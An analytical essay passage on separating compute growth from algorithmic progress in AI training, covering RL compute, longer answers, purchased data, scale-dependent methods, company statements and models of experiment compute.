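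Growth in the chip supply implies a figure in between. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a developer's training compute grew at that rate and its efficiency improved sixfold a year, compute would account for about a third of its progress. But the share of chips used for training can change, and lately much of the new hardware has gone to serving customers.

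### What the label "algorithms" now covers

When a study compares capability with recorded training compute, the remainder covers any gains that compute doesn't explain. Before 2024, these came mostly from better network designs, data and training procedures. The remainder now also includes several things that few people would call algorithms.

Missing RL compute is one of them, since a figure for training compute often covers pretraining alone. If the developer whose recorded compute doubled while its efficiency rose sixfold also began RL that year, used as many FLOP on it as on pretraining, and left it out of the record, then its compute actually grew fourfold and its efficiency threefold. Compute's share of the gain would be 56% instead of the recorded 28%. Few developers added that much RL in a single year. If Nesov's guess about Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 is right, RL added at most 37% to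 pretraining compute there, and the correction would be much smaller.

Longer answers cause a bigger distortion, because they can raise a model's test score without adding to its training FLOP. Under Ord's exchange rate (1,000 times more inference is worth 100 times more training), a 30-fold increase in tokens is worth about ten times the training compute. MIRI's estimate, that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times the inference to perform as well, gives nearly the same answer. Spread over two years, a tenfold gain is about threefold a year, and an analyst would count all of it as algorithmic progress. Both exchange rates are rough, and neither applies to questions that extra tokens can't help with. Still, longer answers alone could explain a large part of the difference between the older threefold estimate and the newer sixfold one.

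The step from GPT-4o to o3 has both problems. Greenblatt guessed that o3's RL run took about as much GPU time as GPT-4's pretraining. Even if it used as many FLOP, and o3's base model used as many as GPT-4o, total training compute grew only about 55%, while Anthropic's index rose 22 points. Judged by FLOP alone, nearly the whole gain would therefore come from methods. Training models to reason at length was a new method, but much of o3's benefit from it came from using more RL and inference compute.

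Developers also pay people to make data and environments. Redwood Research distinguishes this from algorithmic work on data, which most efficiency estimates fail to do. Code that filters web text better, or lets a model generate its own environments, is like an algorithm because a few people can write it and it makes every later FLOP more useful. Data from a large workforce is more like chips, because a company accumulates it by spending money, it doesn't multiply the value of compute in the same way, and nobody can reduce it to a short list of ideas. Greenblatt could not say how much of the gain from o1 to o3 was algorithmic because the larger RL run probably needed many new environments.

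If purchased data explains a lot of the remainder, those gains would be harder for rivals to copy, because a rival can take a training trick from a paper but would have to buy or steal the RL environments. If the supply of experts limits RL, progress labelled "algorithmic" could also slow, even while researchers still have new ideas.

Some progress in methods gets counted as growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that chips get faster every year and developers link more of them together, so engineers have to work hard just to keep the same fraction of peak speed. If they succeed, an outsider sees a bigger run at unchanged utilisation and attributes all of the growth to compute, even though the extra chips would have added far fewer useful FLOP without the engineering.

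After all these deductions, real improvements remain, including better network designs, better optimizers (the rules that turn each computed adjustment into a change in the parameters) and better RL algorithms. A forum reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* credits one recent optimizer, Muon, with roughly a twofold gain, about as much as an earlier generation of optimizers brought. The reply also describes a case that doesn't fit a steady yearly rate. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with about a tenth of their compute. That gap equals more than a year of sixfold progress, but the older model was the more efficient one. No algorithm described in the Gopher paper obviously accounts for this. Careful choice of training data is a likely reason, and a company can keep that secret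 for years.

### When better methods need bigger runs

Compute and methods also interact, so even perfect records would not give one answer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model, with new methods, on 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, however, the new methods would have matched only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of the old ones, a gain of 2.5 times, because some innovations help more in larger runs.

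Davidson asks whether progress could accelerate if compute stopped growing, and he concludes that the effect is small as long as companies measure their gains every few months. In his example, the split between compute and methods depends on which is counted first. Of the company's tenfold rise in effective compute, compute contributed a factor of 3 (48%) if it is counted first and a factor of 4 (60%) if it is counted after methods. Both orders are correct, as they were for the base model and RL. Davidson guesses that companies count compute first when they arrive at the rumoured efficiency gains of tenfold a year, and that order favours methods.

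### Anthropic credits methods, Google credits compute

People inside the companies can see the compute figures, but they disagree on the answer. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he used this to explain how most of the year's Claude models could stay under 10^26 FLOP while some of them set new records, and argued that training compute was no longer a sufficient indicator of capability. His co-founder McCandlish said much the same on the day of the announcement, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026).

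Kaplan has better evidence than any outsider, and the low ceiling makes his claim hard to dismiss. Its scope depends on what he counts as "algorithmic". The usual accounting would include RL environments that Anthropic bought and longer answers that customers pay for. The claim is also weakest for the largest models. Todd attributes the jump to Mythos to extra compute because its price is about five times that of Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests a model about five times larger.

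Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an October 2026 safety report, attributes the model's above-trend score to more compute and more organizational investment. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research.

The two statements can both be true, because Kaplan was explaining a trend and Google was explaining a departure from one. If a company usually doubles its compute and makes its methods six times better each year, its effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If it uses six times the compute one year instead, with the same improvement in methods, its effective compute grows 36-fold. More compute explains all of the extra factor of three, yet methods still account for half of that year's growth on a log scale. "Organizational investment" is also ambiguous. If it means more researchers on the project, others would count part of what Google credited to investment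 as better algorithms.

Each company also had a motive for its statement. Kaplan was arguing against relying on simple limits. Google was assessing whether AI had begun to speed up its own research, and a jump explained by compute is reassuring on that point. Neither motive makes the company's statement false, but the compute and efficiency figures that each company presumably keeps would be better evidence.

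### Do experiments turn compute into algorithms?

Kaplan credited algorithms but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on compute for experiments and other research as on final training runs. A split based on final runs doesn't credit compute for any of the gains from that research.

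Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this idea into a model. A model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, A × C, where C is the compute in the training run and A is the multiplier from methods. A itself grows according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much more experiments help, and β sets how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can hold steady only if E^λ and A^β rise equally fast, so methods end up growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute.

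Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5 times a year. If both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, a figure chosen for illustration, then λ/β, the exponent linking growth in experiment compute to growth in methods, must be about 0.9. The usual accounting attributes 53% of the growth to compute, but in the model methods improve only because experiments grow, so all of the growth depends on compute. If compute only doubled each year, methods would improve about 1.9 times a year instead of 3.5, and the time horizon would grow half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% time horizon of one month arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

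Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on open-weight models. Within Meta's Llama 3.1 family, and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the methods are the same but the training compute differs, so plotting time horizon against compute shows the effect of compute alone. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic axes, a single slope shared by both families explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after adjusting for Meta's use of the same amount of text to train its small and large models. The line flattened somewhat at the top. They don't consider this evidence decisive, and it concerns only the returns to training compute. It doesn't test the step that matters here, from more experiments to better methods.

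The model also assumes that compute and the time horizon both grow at constant rates, but METR's doubling time for the time horizon has fallen from seven months to a little over four. Under the model, compute should therefore be growing about 65% faster on a logarithmic scale. Global chip sales have instead grown more slowly since 2024 than they did in 2023, although the leading developers could have taken a larger share of the chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. Experiment compute might explain it, but that is the input outsiders know least about.

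Another assumption, that training runs and experiments keep fixed shares of total compute, looks wrong for OpenAI, whose final runs probably shrank in 2025 while its total research compute grew. If anything, this exception is the clearest example of the general argument. When final runs stay the same size and experiments double, the usual accounting attributes the whole gain to methods, even though a larger compute budget helped produce it.

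The assumption most open to question is that researchers don't matter. Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their main model, which rules out any runaway progress from AI systems improving their own software. When they add labour in an appendix, the result barely changes if labour and compute grow at similar rates, but it does change if their growth rates diverge. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With those weights and λ/β at 0.9, if labour keeps growing fourfold a year while compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold, progress slows by 37% instead of 50%. Compute still matters a great deal in that case, but a company could make up for some of a shortage with more researchers, or with AI agents that do researchers' work.

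Tadepalli uses the formula to question METR's estimate that AI help accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Ideas are of little use without the compute to test them, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. If Anthropic's compute grew in proportion to its researchers' productivity, AI help would account for less than half of the acceleration. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that Anthropic bought compute in that proportion. Even the redacted evidence may not settle this, since METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

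Developers with few chips provide some evidence on this question. DeepSeek pretrained V3 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024, and the model scored 4 points above GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, although Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's training used about 13 times as much compute. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than OpenAI and had clearly found or borrowed a large gain in efficiency. If it mostly borrowed that gain, the experiments behind it ran on someone else's chips.
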